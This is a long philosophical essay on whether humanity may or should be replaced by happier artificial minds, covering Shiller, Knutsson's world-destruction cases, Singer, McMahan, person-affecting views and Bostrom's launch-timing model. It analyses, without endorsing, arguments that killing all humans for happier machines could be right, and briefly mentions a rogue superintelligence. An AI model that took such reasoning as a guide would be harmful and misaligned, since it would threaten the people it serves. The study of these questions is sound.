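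This reply answers the claim that only humans can have worthwhile struggles. But if a good life requires some failure and frustration, the best machine life will contain them too, and the gap between it and a good human life may be smaller than the case for replacement suggests.

Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller replies that human bodies are difficult to alter because nobody designed them for repair, and that our traits result from complex interactions between genes and environment, so removing one defect may create a larger problem elsewhere. He also thought in 2017 that artificial intelligence was progressing much faster than psychology was in curing our emotional problems. Medicine could prove these forecasts wrong, but his point about resources does not depend on them, since even a perfectly healthy human needs farmland. However, he compares only the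 benefits of the two options. Improving humans would let people still have descendants, so it could be the better choice even if it produced somewhat less welfare.

The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, and that we should preserve them for the same reason we preserve gorillas and blue whales. Shiller agrees that something would be lost if identical machines covered the Earth, but replies that designed creatures could vary far more than humans, who share much the same body, psychology and interests. That is plausible, but it conflicts with Danaher's way of reducing the harm to the last generation, because the more the machines differ from us, the less likely they are to carry on with anything we care about.

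Shiller replies to those who value natural diversity that humans have destroyed a great deal of it, and that machines could live on part of the Earth and return the rest to nature. This reply is in tension with the thesis that we should end all animal life, which he calls about as plausible as his own. He adds that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. But the non-identity problem makes it hard to say who would be treated unfairly, since a human with a life worth living could not have been one of the machines.

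Finally, he falls back on keeping a token number of humans, because any value in preserving a species probably doesn't depend on a large population. This is his most effective reply, since it gives the objector nearly everything she asked for while requiring little of the machines. But it gives up the case for extinction, leaving only a case for a much smaller humanity.

*Eigenism* (2026) offers a different version of the diversity objection. It holds that individuals, human or artificial, carry the most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to a community. It uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that credits each member of a group with what they add, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. If ten identical machines can each supply something that the group needs only once, each gets a tenth of the credit. This counts against filling the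 world with interchangeable, disconnected machines. It is a much weaker objection to Shiller's argument, because the machines that replace us could be varied and closely involved with one another.

### Reading the argument backwards

Shiller says his argument may be read as a reductio, which discredits assumptions by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* allows the same reading of a related argument. It argues that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves much lower priority than it now gets, but it takes no stand on whether to accept that conclusion or reject the principles.

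Shiller suggests three ways a sceptic might disagree with him. The first is to deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. He finds this reasonable, especially the doubt about knowing, but warns that it does not answer the moral question and that advances in the science of mind might undermine it. The second is to say that humans have some value that machines cannot replace. He thinks the obvious candidate is naturalness, but considers it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue. The third is to hold that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents.

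His list omits two less drastic options. The sceptic could accept that we owe future generations a great deal, but no more than they need for a decent life. Or she could accept the Future Beneficence Principle in full and deny that ending the human line would be a small loss.

Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), a short published reply to Shiller, argues instead that humans have been improving their lives by becoming more artificial ever since they invented language and writing, and did not need AI to do so. This is a good reason not to prize naturalness, but Shiller doesn't prize it either. And learning to write changes people without ending their species, so it isn't a precedent for what he proposes.

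### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça proposed in 2024 that we consider creating artificial successors in case the Earth becomes completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. The successors would be AI systems with extensive knowledge and typically human dispositions, rather than uploaded minds, which Lavazza and Vilaça think would be difficult to achieve. Torres associated the proposal with "digital eugenics". In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that he and Lavazza advocate neither human extinction nor replacement by superior beings. They assume that extinction is imminent and irreversible, and argue that preserving some of what is valuable about humans would then be better than doing nothing.

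This case is much easier than Shiller's because the interests of humans and machines don't conflict. In Shiller's case, human descendants could have used the land and energy that go to the machines. Here there will be no human descendants whatever anyone does, so the choice is between machines and nothing. Someone who counts human welfare a thousand times as heavily as machine welfare can still prefer the machines. So can someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for the end of humanity, since humanity ends either way. Strictly speaking, the machines don't replace humans, because they take nothing that humans would have used.

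Some conflict remains before the catastrophe, while people are deciding how to prepare for it. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, suggests that the effort might be better directed at preventing extinction. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10%, and that a society can either reduce it to 9% or pay for successors who are certain to survive. Prevention adds one percentage point to the chance of a human future, while the successors would replace humanity in 10% of cases. Creating them therefore has the higher expected value only if the machines' future would be worth more than a tenth of the human one. Lavazza and Vilaça reply in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that trying to avoid extinction seems compatible with their approach. The two aims may still compete for money, however, and Erler concedes that it might be irresponsible to prepare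 only for success.

The insurance might also fail if AI caused the extinction, since a rogue superintelligence could interfere with the successors. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might already be in place and able to resist it. Erler points out that a friendly AI powerful enough to resist the rogue one should also be able to save the humans.

Erler's other doubt is about what the insurance would preserve. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that the successors might be psychologically continuous with us without conscious experience. Erler doesn't find this incoherent. On some views of personal identity, a person survives if enough of her beliefs, desires and memories carry over, and if these could exist without experience, we might survive our own extinction as unconscious machines. But he doubts that such survival would be worth much. He thinks few people would want extra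 years spent like a sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant pianists without being aware of the music.

Erler concludes that the case for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious and inherited our better qualities. But a society that had such machines ready before any catastrophe would be close to the situation Shiller describes. If the machines' lives went better than human lives with the same resources, people would have to decide whether to keep the machines in reserve or make room for them even though humanity could still survive.

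## Killing, rights and consent

People who want grandchildren could stop the voluntary extinction that Shiller proposes, but someone with enough power might override them. Suppose that, in the invented society described earlier, the 100 people now alive refuse to make way for the 5,000 machines, and a ruler can create the machines only by killing everyone painlessly and taking the land. The machines would have a total welfare of 475,000, compared with 77,000 for the humans if they carried on. If the ruler should do whatever produces the greatest total, she should kill all 100 people.

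*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes a case of this kind, called Suboptimal Earth. Someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, so that the future sum of welfare is greater. The case tests traditional total act-utilitarianism, the maximizing form of the total view, which implies that the killing is right. The successors needn't be super-beneficiaries, because any increase in the total is enough. In the invented society, a total of 77,001 would be sufficient. In a companion case, Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world without any suffering, so the killer cannot defend the killing by claiming that their lives were bad.

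### Two theories that approve of killing everyone

Knutsson uses these cases to defend negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering. Its critics say that it would require killing everyone, since the dead do not suffer. The philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made this objection in Swedish in 1955, against his own form of consequentialism, and R. N. Smart made it in English in 1958. Philosophers have repeated it ever since, often while favouring traditional utilitarianism. Yet in 1984 Dale Jamieson wrote that many philosophers rejected total utilitarianism because it seemed to permit killing everyone painlessly if equally happy people replaced them. According to Knutsson, academic writers have barely mentioned that argument since.

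Knutsson concludes that such arguments are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism, so they are not a reason to give up the negative theory for the traditional one. This only compares the two theories, and both could survive the arguments or both could fail.

He finds it harder to accept the killings that traditional utilitarianism would justify. People who approve of a killing usually do so because it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Creating happier beings does not seem a good enough reason. Traditional utilitarianism would even justify some replacements that add to the world's suffering. Suppose humanity's future held 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and the successors' future held 1,000 and 300. Replacement would raise the balance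 from 80 to 700, but a negative utilitarian would forbid it because there would be fifteen times as much suffering.

This part of the comparison is less secure. Negative utilitarianism would also justify killing everyone in a paradise to prevent some mild, brief discomfort, and few people would call that the lesser evil. Knutsson is less troubled by this than most, because he denies that there is any positive welfare to lose. He reports that even at the high points of his life his main feeling was relief. People who remember enjoying themselves will judge differently. But a defender of humanity doesn't need to know which theory has worse implications, because traditional utilitarianism would justify the killing in Suboptimal Earth either way.

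### Replaceable pigs and irreplaceable persons

An older version of the problem comes from arguments about eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen remarked that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since without it there would be hardly any pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. It assumes that we can make up for killing one animal by creating another whose life will be as pleasant as the first animal's would have been.

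Singer thinks that total utilitarians must accept this in principle. If we should create as many happy beings as possible, we should get rid of almost all humans and fill the planet with far more small happy animals. And if animals are replaceable, so are humans with similar minds. Singer imagines parents who order a clone of each newborn child as a source of organs. Like the pig, the clone exists because there is demand for its body. Geneticists ensure that it never develops beyond the mental level of an infant, and it lives happily until doctors painlessly kill it for its organs.

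What Singer calls the prior existence view limits replaceability by counting only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. The ruler then cannot appeal to the machines' welfare, because the machines will exist only if she kills. But because of the non-identity problem, the view also gives us no reason to spare distant generations a ruined climate. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, adds that it gives us no reason, apart from the effects on others, to avoid creating someone whose life will be wholly miserable. Like neutrality about creating happy beings, the view would also stop protecting humans once somebody had built the machines.

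Singer once suggested applying the total view to beings who are not self-aware and the prior existence view to those who are. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) recounts that he dropped the idea in the second edition of *Practical Ethics*. His main limit on replacement relies instead on preference utilitarianism, which is concerned with how far beings get what they want. A self-aware being can want to go on living, and killing it thwarts that desire. An animal with no sense of its own future has no such desire, so Singer thinks that birth and death cancel each other out for this animal. Singer had also argued in *Killing humans and killing animals* that species is irrelevant. The limit depends on the capacity to see oneself as a distinct being with a future, and replacing a machine with that capacity would be as hard to justify as replacing a person.

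The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why, if a preference utilitarian lets other people's preferences outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire couldn't outweigh it too. Singer replied that we gain nothing by creating a desire just to satisfy it, just as nobody makes herself thirsty because there is plenty of water to drink. He compared a new desire to a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the desire merely cancels. If he is right, the satisfied desires of any number of machines would not make up for the thwarted desires of the people who died.

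But everyone has some desires that remain unsatisfied. If each of these counts as a debit, even the happiest life has a slightly negative value overall, and it would have been better if nobody had been born. Singer responded to this problem by allowing that lives also contain goods, such as happiness, whose value does not depend on anyone's existing preferences. McMahan argues that this concession removes the protection for persons. If the happiness in a new life can outweigh the frustrations in that life, the happiness in enough new lives can outweigh one person's desire to go on living. Singer could prevent this by giving preferences absolute priority over happiness, but then it would be wrong to have children. So persons still seem to be replaceable, if not by one new life then by many.

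Singer conceded part of this. In a reply to critics in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals* (2011), he wrote that the debit view rules out killing a being in order to create another whose life is equally good, but does not show that we could never justify killing one being to replace it with another whose life is much better. This distinction hardly matters for farm animals, since one pig's life is much like the next, but it matters a great deal if the replacement is a machine with a hundred times a human's welfare.

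### What an unstoppable ruler should do

Utilitarians have spent decades responding to smaller cases, such as the surgeon who could kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. Many of their replies point to things that would go wrong in practice. To test these replies, suppose that the ruler can kill everyone instantly and painlessly, that nobody can resist or punish her, and that she has good reason to think the machines will work.

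Some utilitarians might say that she should go ahead, especially those who believe that only experiences matter, regardless of whose they are. Knutsson quotes the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who pictures a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot and asks why we would not step down in favour of such beings. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never endorsed killing everyone to bring this about. Tännsjö does think that the surgeon should kill the one patient, if there are no bad side effects. He attributes our reluctance to evolution, which made us recoil from killing with direct physical force, though he thinks the use of force has no moral importance in itself. That explains our reaction to a surgeon using a knife better than our reaction to a ruler pressing a button, which many people would find at least as appalling. A utilitarian can still consistently accept the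 conclusion, but people who feel sure that the killing is wrong have been given no reason to change their minds.

A more popular reply is that killing would not produce the most welfare. People resist being killed, and a group known to favour killing everyone would find few allies, so utilitarians usually achieve more by compromise. A botched attempt might also prevent the good future or fill it with suffering. Knutsson accepts these points and finds it plausible that a traditional utilitarian should want a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI. But the ruler needs no allies and has little reason to expect failure.

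Her power does not remove one stranger side effect. In a very large universe, other agents may face similar choices, and some of them will have values she would hate. Her decision is some evidence about theirs. On certain theories of rational choice, she should count this against killing, because if she kills, they are more likely to kill too. Knutsson thinks this argument helps both kinds of utilitarian equally. But it is a fragile defence of humanity because it depends on what distant strangers are like and how many there are. A discovery in cosmology could show that there are too few to matter.

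R. M. Hare, who taught Singer, defended a two-level view, on which people should mostly follow firm moral rules because they do more harm when they try to calculate consequences. On this view, a person with the best habits of character would never seriously consider killing everyone. Knutsson answers that the two-level view is about how to make decisions and does not change what makes an action right, so the killing could still be right even if no decent person would do it. He also doubts that the same habits are best for everyone. With so much welfare at stake, it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be prepared to kill. And if, on Hare's view, people should ever set the rules aside and calculate, a choice on this scale is an obvious time to do so.

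On a typical version of rule utilitarianism, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would produce the most welfare if everyone accepted them. Those rules would surely forbid murder, so the ruler would act wrongly even if the outcome were better. Knutsson's argument is about act utilitarianism and does not apply to this view. However, it is hard to explain why the best rules would not make an exception for Suboptimal Earth. People who knew about the exception would live in fear, which is a reason to leave it out. But their fear would last only until somebody used the exception, whereas the machines' happiness could continue for ages. A rule utilitarian who still refuses to include the exception seems to value the rule against murder for more than its results.

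The ruler might also distrust her own reasoning. Plenty of tyrants have persuaded themselves that mass killing would lead to a better world, and anyone who reaches that conclusion should suspect a mistake. In the invented society, however, she would need a great deal of distrust. Even if failure would leave nothing at all, a 17% chance of success gives the killing an expected total of 80,750, which is more than the 77,000 from letting people live. With happier machines, an even smaller chance would be enough. (Longtermists have also appealed to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, which is a different reply.)

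Perhaps the ruler should have bound herself in advance, by giving up some of her power or making herself answerable to others. Everyone else has reason to stop anyone from gaining such power. These precautions are sensible, but they apply before she has her chance and do not change the verdict once she has it. The verdict also does not depend on whether she is a utilitarian. If a tyrant kills everyone out of hatred and happy machines happen to take humanity's place, a version of act-utilitarianism that judges acts by their actual results implies that he acted rightly.

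### Persons as containers

Some critics think that utilitarians already go wrong in how they regard persons, before any question of killing arises. Singer says that on the total view, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles for something valuable, and it does not matter if one breaks so long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure cannot exist outside a conscious being. John Rawls complained more abstractly that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons.

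Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, argues that the complaint that utilitarianism treats people as mere receptacles for value is fair to crude forms of the theory but not to the best one. A crude utilitarian wants more pleasure and less pain, and people matter to her only as the places where these occur. A better one relieves someone's agony because it is bad for him. If she became convinced that a certain pain was good for him, she would no longer see a reason to remove it for its own sake, whereas the crude utilitarian would.

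A utilitarian might still treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. Saving either would add the same amount of welfare, so she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that this is a deep moral mistake. Connie cares about each victim only as a contribution to total welfare, just as we value banknotes only for what they can buy. But a utilitarian can hold that each person's welfare is a separate good that matters in its own right. She would then be torn between the victims. Even if she could help one much more than the other, she would regret the other's loss for that person's sake.

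Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's objection that the view Chappell attacks is a straw man. Lazar argues that total well-being just is everyone's individual well-being taken together, so nobody could value the total for itself and the parts only as means. One of Chappell's examples suggests that someone could. He is completely indifferent between a massage for his left foot and an equally pleasant one for his right, because he wants the pleasure and does not value each foot's pleasure separately. Someone could have the same attitude to people, though it would be a terrible one.

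Chappell's reply implies that the ruler should mourn each of her subjects individually, but it does not change the verdict that she should kill them all. He does not claim otherwise, and allows that critics may still think utilitarianism gives the wrong verdicts about what to do. A defender of humanity could, however, appeal to a difference between the subjects and the machines. The ruler can care about each subject in particular, but there is no particular machine to care about until she builds the machines. Chappell leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating new, happier ones.

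He also suggests that death is bad beyond the happiness it prevents, because it cuts short a person's plans and projects. If so, killing someone to make room for a slightly happier substitute would make things worse. That answers the mildest versions of Suboptimal Earth, in which the successors are only slightly better off. In the invented society, though, the machines' total welfare is 398,000 higher than the humans'. To cancel that gain, each of the 100 deaths would have to count for an extra 3,980, about as much as the welfare of 57 whole human lives.

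### Rights as limits on pursuing the good

A right not to be killed protects people more directly, because it limits what others may do to bring about a better outcome. Nozick called such limits side constraints, to distinguish them from goals. Someone whose goal is to minimise murders should commit one murder if that prevents five, but a constraint against murder forbids this. A believer in constraints therefore needs to deny only consequentialism to conclude that the ruler may not kill anyone. She can still agree that the machines' world would be better, by any amount.

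McMahan finds no acceptable form of utilitarianism that makes persons irreplaceable. He believes that an existing person's interest in living gives us a stronger reason than the good of creating someone new, but the good of creating enough new people could outweigh it. He therefore adds constraints against harming or killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He doesn't consider these constraints absolute, so replacing a person might in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, though he thinks it never would be in practice.

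Machines could make such extreme conditions more likely. If a large enough gain can override a constraint, billions of superb lives might be enough. A defender of constraints could answer that only some kinds of gain count. Perhaps we may kill one innocent person to save a million others, but not to create a million happy ones, because beings who never exist lose nothing. This distinction would forbid the killing in Suboptimal Earth, however happy the successors would be. It would help the defender less if the machines already existed and would die without the resources that humans were using.

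McMahan also holds that constraints are stronger for beings with greater psychological capacities, so it is worse to inflict a given harm on a person than on an animal that is not self-aware. If this scale continues above the human level, machines with much greater capacities would have stronger protection than humans. A human's right would not weaken, because it depends on the human's own capacities. But if someone had to violate either a human's right or a machine's, violating the human's might be less wrong.

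### Who could agree to the end of humanity

These arguments give no one a reason to object if people die out because they choose not to have children, as in Shiller's non-violent version. No one dies early, and grandchildren who never exist have no rights. A right to make one's own reproductive decisions protects couples who don't want children as much as couples who do. Rights therefore forbid Suboptimal Earth and forced sterilisation but permit voluntary extinction.

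Rights also make consent matter in a way it doesn't for an act-utilitarian, who objects to overriding a refusal only because doing so would reduce someone's welfare. If people have rights, they can often waive them, so an act that would otherwise wrong someone may be permissible because she agrees to it. But she can waive only her own rights, so although she may leave her farm to a machine or decide to have no children, she cannot make either decision for her neighbour.

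Suppose 90 of the 100 people vote to let the machines replace humanity. Majorities can legitimately decide many things, such as taxes and the use of public land, and the losers accept losing partly because they may win next time, but there would be no next time after a vote that ended humanity. If the 90 respect the rights of the ten, humanity may become very small but need not disappear. If they sterilise the ten, they violate those rights, and 99 people sterilising one would be no better.

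The majority could also act less directly, for example by giving the machines all the public land and leaving the ten with too little to raise a family on. This would amount to coercion if the ten had a claim to a share of the land, which depends on what a fair division would be. Even if the ten had enough land, their children would grow up with few teachers, doctors or possible partners. The ten would have reason to be unhappy about this, but it is hard to see what they could demand, since nobody is obliged to have children for their sake.

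If everyone freely agreed to humanity's replacement, it would violate no one's rights. Suppose everyone alive became a convinced utilitarian, learned that happier beings could take their place, and freely decided to have no children. An outsider who tried to stop them would be putting his own view of their future above that of everyone who had to live it. He could still think that they were making a terrible mistake, or that humanity has a value they were wrong to give up.

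Agreement like this would be difficult to obtain even if nobody objected. Infants cannot consent. If the process took several generations, those alive at the start could not consent for people born later, who would have to remain free to change their minds and have children. People would also have to know what they were agreeing to, and in a gradual displacement they would not, even if each had consented to their own step.

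Consent could at most make replacement permissible. People may keep a right they are free to waive, so those who have not agreed to make way for machines have no duty to do so merely because others have agreed.

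## Benefit to existing people and benefit to humans

Someone who thinks that only welfare matters can't object to replacement by appealing to a right not to be killed, but she can still ask whose welfare counts. Almost all the welfare in the machines' world belongs to the machines, so if she may leave it out, the case for replacement fails. She might leave it out because the machines do not exist yet, or because they are not human.

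### Making people happy

Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) gives a well-known argument for ignoring those who do not yet exist. Critics had claimed that utilitarians must have as many happy children as possible. Narveson replied that a utilitarian duty always depends on how an act changes somebody's happiness. Leaving aside the effects on parents and neighbours, having a happy child does not increase anybody's happiness, because the child did not exist before and so cannot be happier than before.

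He imagined a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average will go up because the Martians will count as Fervians, but no existing Fervian will be any happier. By the same reasoning, filling the world with happy machines would not make any existing person happier.

Narveson thought that a couple should not have a child who would be miserable. A couple who stay childless have not failed to make their child happy, because there is no child, but a couple who have a miserable child have caused someone's misery. By this reasoning, the happiness of future machines would not be a reason to build them, though their misery would be a reason not to.

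Narveson later put the view in a slogan, that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) shares this intuition and thinks it is our most common one on the subject. Narveson held that, apart from effects on other people, the size of population we prefer is purely a matter of taste. If so, whether any humans come after us is presumably a matter of taste too.

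### Strong and weak person-affecting views

In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit called Narveson's kind of principle "person-affecting". An impersonal principle might tell us to increase happiness, whereas a person-affecting one might say that it is better to do what affects people for the better. Hong divides person-affecting views into strong and weak. On a strong view, one world is better or worse than another only if somebody is better or worse off in it. On a weak view, this condition applies to only one important respect in which worlds can be better or worse, and other respects may outweigh it.

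The non-identity problem partly motivates weak views. On a strong view, a depleted world is no worse if its inhabitants would otherwise never have existed, but on a weak view, total or average welfare can also count. Hong points out that weak views therefore do not block replacement. If ten much happier machines take a human's place, nobody benefits, so the world has not improved in the person-affecting respect. But total and average welfare have risen, so the world may be better overall. Giving the person-affecting respect more weight would not block replacement if the human is not yet born, because then nobody is worse off either.

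On strong views, the argument fails only because the two populations are incomparable, and Hong explains why they could not instead be equally good. Suppose a world of humans and a world in which a machine called Super Siri has replaced one of them are equally good. Now make Siri a hundred times happier and leave everyone else as they were. This third world is better than the second because Siri gains, so it must also be better than the first. But nobody in the third world is better off than they were in the first, where Siri did not exist. On a strong view, the third world therefore cannot be better than the first, so defenders of such a view must deny that the first two worlds were equally good to avoid the contradiction.

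Hong concludes that person-affecting views must treat any two populations with different members as incomparable. This would protect humanity from the argument for replacement, but it has a very serious drawback. If a ruler kills everyone and builds happy machines, the resulting population has different members from the one that would have carried on, so her world would be neither better nor worse. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes Ralf Bader's version, which allows populations of the same size to be compared by their total welfare. That version would not avoid the problem if the machines outnumber the humans.

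A more useful limit is what Singer calls the prior existence view, which leaves out anyone whose existence depends on the choice. Thornley calls these people "extra".

### One choice counted four ways

Suppose that 10 billion people are alive now. If humanity continues, they and 90 billion later humans each have a welfare of 80. If humanity voluntarily lets machines replace it, the people now alive each have a welfare of 90, no later humans exist, and 1,000 billion machines each have a welfare of 100. In a third future, someone creates the same machines and kills the people now alive, whose shortened lives each have a welfare of only 10. The totals below are in billions of units of welfare.

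| Whose welfare | Humanity carries on | Voluntary replacement | Replacement by killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, total | 800 | 900 | 100 |
| All humans, total | 8,000 | 900 | 100 |
| All sentient beings, total | 8,000 | 100,900 | 100,100 |
| All humans, average per person | 80 | 90 | 10 |

Killing everyone beats carrying on only if we count all sentient beings. Voluntary replacement beats carrying on in every row except the total for all humans. So counting only existing people protects them from being killed but does not protect humanity's continuation, because that row leaves out the 90 billion people who would never be born. Counting all future humans does protect it, because the welfare those people would have had comes to 7,200, while the living gain only 100 from dying out.

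If dying out left existing people with a welfare level of 79 instead of 90, counting only their welfare would favour humanity carrying on. But the existence of 90 billion people would then depend on a small difference in the welfare of those already alive.

The protection against killing is also weaker than it looks in the table, because it covers existing people only as a group. Suppose killing one billion of them leaves the victims at 10 and the other nine billion at 90. Existing people then have a total of 820, which is more than 800. Protecting each person also requires rights, or some other limit on adding up gains and losses.

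It also matters whether extra people count for anything. On what Thornley calls hard views, we may never harm existing people to create happy ones. On soft views, we may do so if the new lives are good enough, but we never have to. A soft view might therefore permit the killing in the example for the sake of the machines, unless it included a separate rule against killing.

Judging by the average for all humans leads to the same verdicts here as judging by the total for existing people, but for a different reason. Suppose that existing people will be at 80 whatever happens, and that later humans would be at 79. If humanity continued, the average would fall to 79.1, so anyone who wanted the highest average would prefer extinction, although it would benefit nobody. This is the king of Fervia's mistake in reverse, since extinction raises the average only because fewer people are counted.

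The widest count may have supporters outside philosophy. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that a large fraction of people involved in AI development lean towards maximising total welfare across all sentient beings. On that view, the 10 billion existing people would account for less than one percent of the welfare at stake.

### When death is only a risk

The killer in the example leaves everyone now alive far worse off. Counting only existing people protects them less when death is a risk rather than a certainty and the survivors stand to gain a great deal.

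Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching AI far more capable than any human would be in the interest of people now alive, if it might kill them all. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

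These figures concern life expectancy alone, and Bostrom then considers waiting while the technology becomes safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. His formula then gives a wait of about nine years, after which the launch still has a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting 50 years would bring the risk below 4%, but by then about seven in ten of the people alive at the start would have died. Someone who also cared about later generations would have reason to wait longer, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living, while a delay might do them little harm. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be best from an impersonal standpoint if they made extinction less likely.

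He deliberately leaves future generations and the moral status of digital minds out of the model, and says the model does not by itself support any policy. A disastrous launch also might not count as replacement, since it need not leave any successors. But the model shows that concern for existing people does little to protect humanity's continuation, even when none of them wants humanity to end. They could rationally accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for much longer lives.

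Bostrom adds that existing people would not all want the same launch date. Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so the date that is best on average could be too early for many young people.

### The costs of leaving out extra people

Counting only existing people runs into the non-identity problem. Some person-affecting views, which Thornley calls wide, avoid it by pairing people in one possible future with different people in another. If a couple could have either a healthy child at welfare 100 or a different, unhealthy child at welfare 1, these views treat the two children as counterparts and imply that the couple should have the healthy one.

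A wide view might revive the case for replacement. Wide views typically pair as many individuals as possible. In the example, the 90 billion later humans at 80 would have 90 billion of the machines, at 100, as counterparts. That is a gain of 20 each, or 1,800 in total. The other 910 billion machines have no counterparts, so they don't count, but the gain still exceeds the 700 that existing people lose if someone kills them. If we add up these gains and losses, a wide view favours even the killing. A defender of humanity could refuse to pair humans with machines, but she would need a reason for treating them differently, and leaving out extra people was meant to make such a reason unnecessary.

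Thornley also describes a case in which everyone now alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person scratches his finger, which will hurt him slightly. If only welfare matters, a hard view implies that it would be wrong for him to scratch it, however many wonderful lives depend on it. Many people who are neutral about having more children would still find this absurd. They may think that the end of humanity is bad for reasons other than welfare, or they may be less neutral than they thought.

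Thornley's main objection concerns people who divide. Suppose surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, share her psychology, and her stream of consciousness continues into both. Without the operation, Anna will live a life at welfare 80. With it, she will live at 70 until the operation, and Lefty and Righty will each have 100 afterwards. The question is whether Lefty and Righty are extra people.

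If they are, only Anna's own figures count, and a hard view forbids the operation because 70 is less than 80. But the operation seems good for Anna. If only Lefty came out of it, Anna would have gained a long and happy future in every way that matters, and it is hard to see how she could lose by having Righty as well. The hard view, which is supposed to be based on what is good for people, would then forbid something that is good for the only person who already exists.

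Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight leads to a similar problem. Suppose that Anna would have 10 before the operation, and that Lefty and Righty would have 60 each after it. At half weight this comes to 70, less than the 80 she would have if left whole, so the view still favours not splitting. Thornley argues that she should prefer to split, using a comparison with another operation that gives her 10, Lefty 90 and Righty 10. If only Lefty existed afterwards, this second operation would be better for her than 80, and Righty's existence takes nothing away from her. Giving Lefty and Righty 60 each is better still, since it is more equal and adds up to more.

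The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty in full. But then creating happy people by division is as good as making existing people happy, and the problems of total utilitarianism return. If people with wonderful lives could each split into enough people whose lives were barely worth living, they would be morally required to do so. Thornley calls this implication Repugnant Fission.

One reply is that Repugnant Fission is less bad than the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion, because splitting benefits the people who split. Thornley answers that each of the resulting people is also continuous with someone who could have had a wonderful life, which arguably makes Repugnant Fission worse. He admits that he has run out of arguments about another comparison, which involves giving up present welfare for a tiny chance of a huge number of later divisions. His objection shows that leaving extra people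 out has fewer advantages than it seemed to, but not that we ought to count them.

Nobody can perform this operation, but software is easy to copy, which makes the objection more pressing for anyone who hopes to block replacement. Suppose one person now alive could become a digital mind, and someone could run 1,000 billion copies of her, each at welfare 100. If the copies count the way Anna's successors might, their 100,000 billion units of welfare belong in the row for existing people. That row would then favour the machines as strongly as the row for all sentient beings does, and would no longer protect everyone else from being killed.

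### Counting only humans

Counting only benefits to humans, whenever they live, gives the result that a defender of humanity wants. In the example, carrying on scores 8,000, compared with 900 for voluntary replacement and 100 for killing. This approach also avoids the non-identity problem, because it counts the people who would live in a depleted world, whoever they turn out to be.

But it does not protect the living from being sacrificed for other humans. Suppose someone could kill the 10 billion people now alive and use frozen embryos to raise 90 billion humans with a welfare of 90 instead of 80. Total human welfare would be 8,200, compared with 8,000 from carrying on. Anyone who adds up human welfare also faces the Repugnant Conclusion, with humans in place of machines.

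Counting only benefits to humans also requires a boundary between humans and everyone else. If a person who becomes a digital mind is still human, her copies may be human as well, and the total for all humans would favour them. If she is no longer human, she stopped counting when she changed, even if she remembers her childhood and still loves her children. People who altered their bodies gradually would raise the same question, but there would be no obvious point at which to ask it.

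The most serious charge against the limit is speciesism, which critics define as giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and which they compare to racism. A toothache is bad because of how it feels to whoever has it. If a machine's toothache felt the same, it would be hard to say why it should matter less, but under a strict reading of the limit it wouldn't matter at all. If the machines in the example lived in agony at −100, the total for all humans would still be 900. Building them would count as an improvement if it raised every living person from 80 to 81 and left later humans as they were. The limit would also make cruelty to a dog objectionable only because of its effects on people.

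A milder version gives other beings some weight but humans more. Human welfare would have to count just over 14 times as much as machine welfare for carrying on to be better than voluntary replacement. One day of a human's headache would then matter about as much as two weeks of the same headache in a machine. With ten times as many machines, human welfare would have to count over 140 times as much. Enough machines would outweigh humans at any fixed weight, and a weight that rises with the number of machines seems chosen to get the desired answer.

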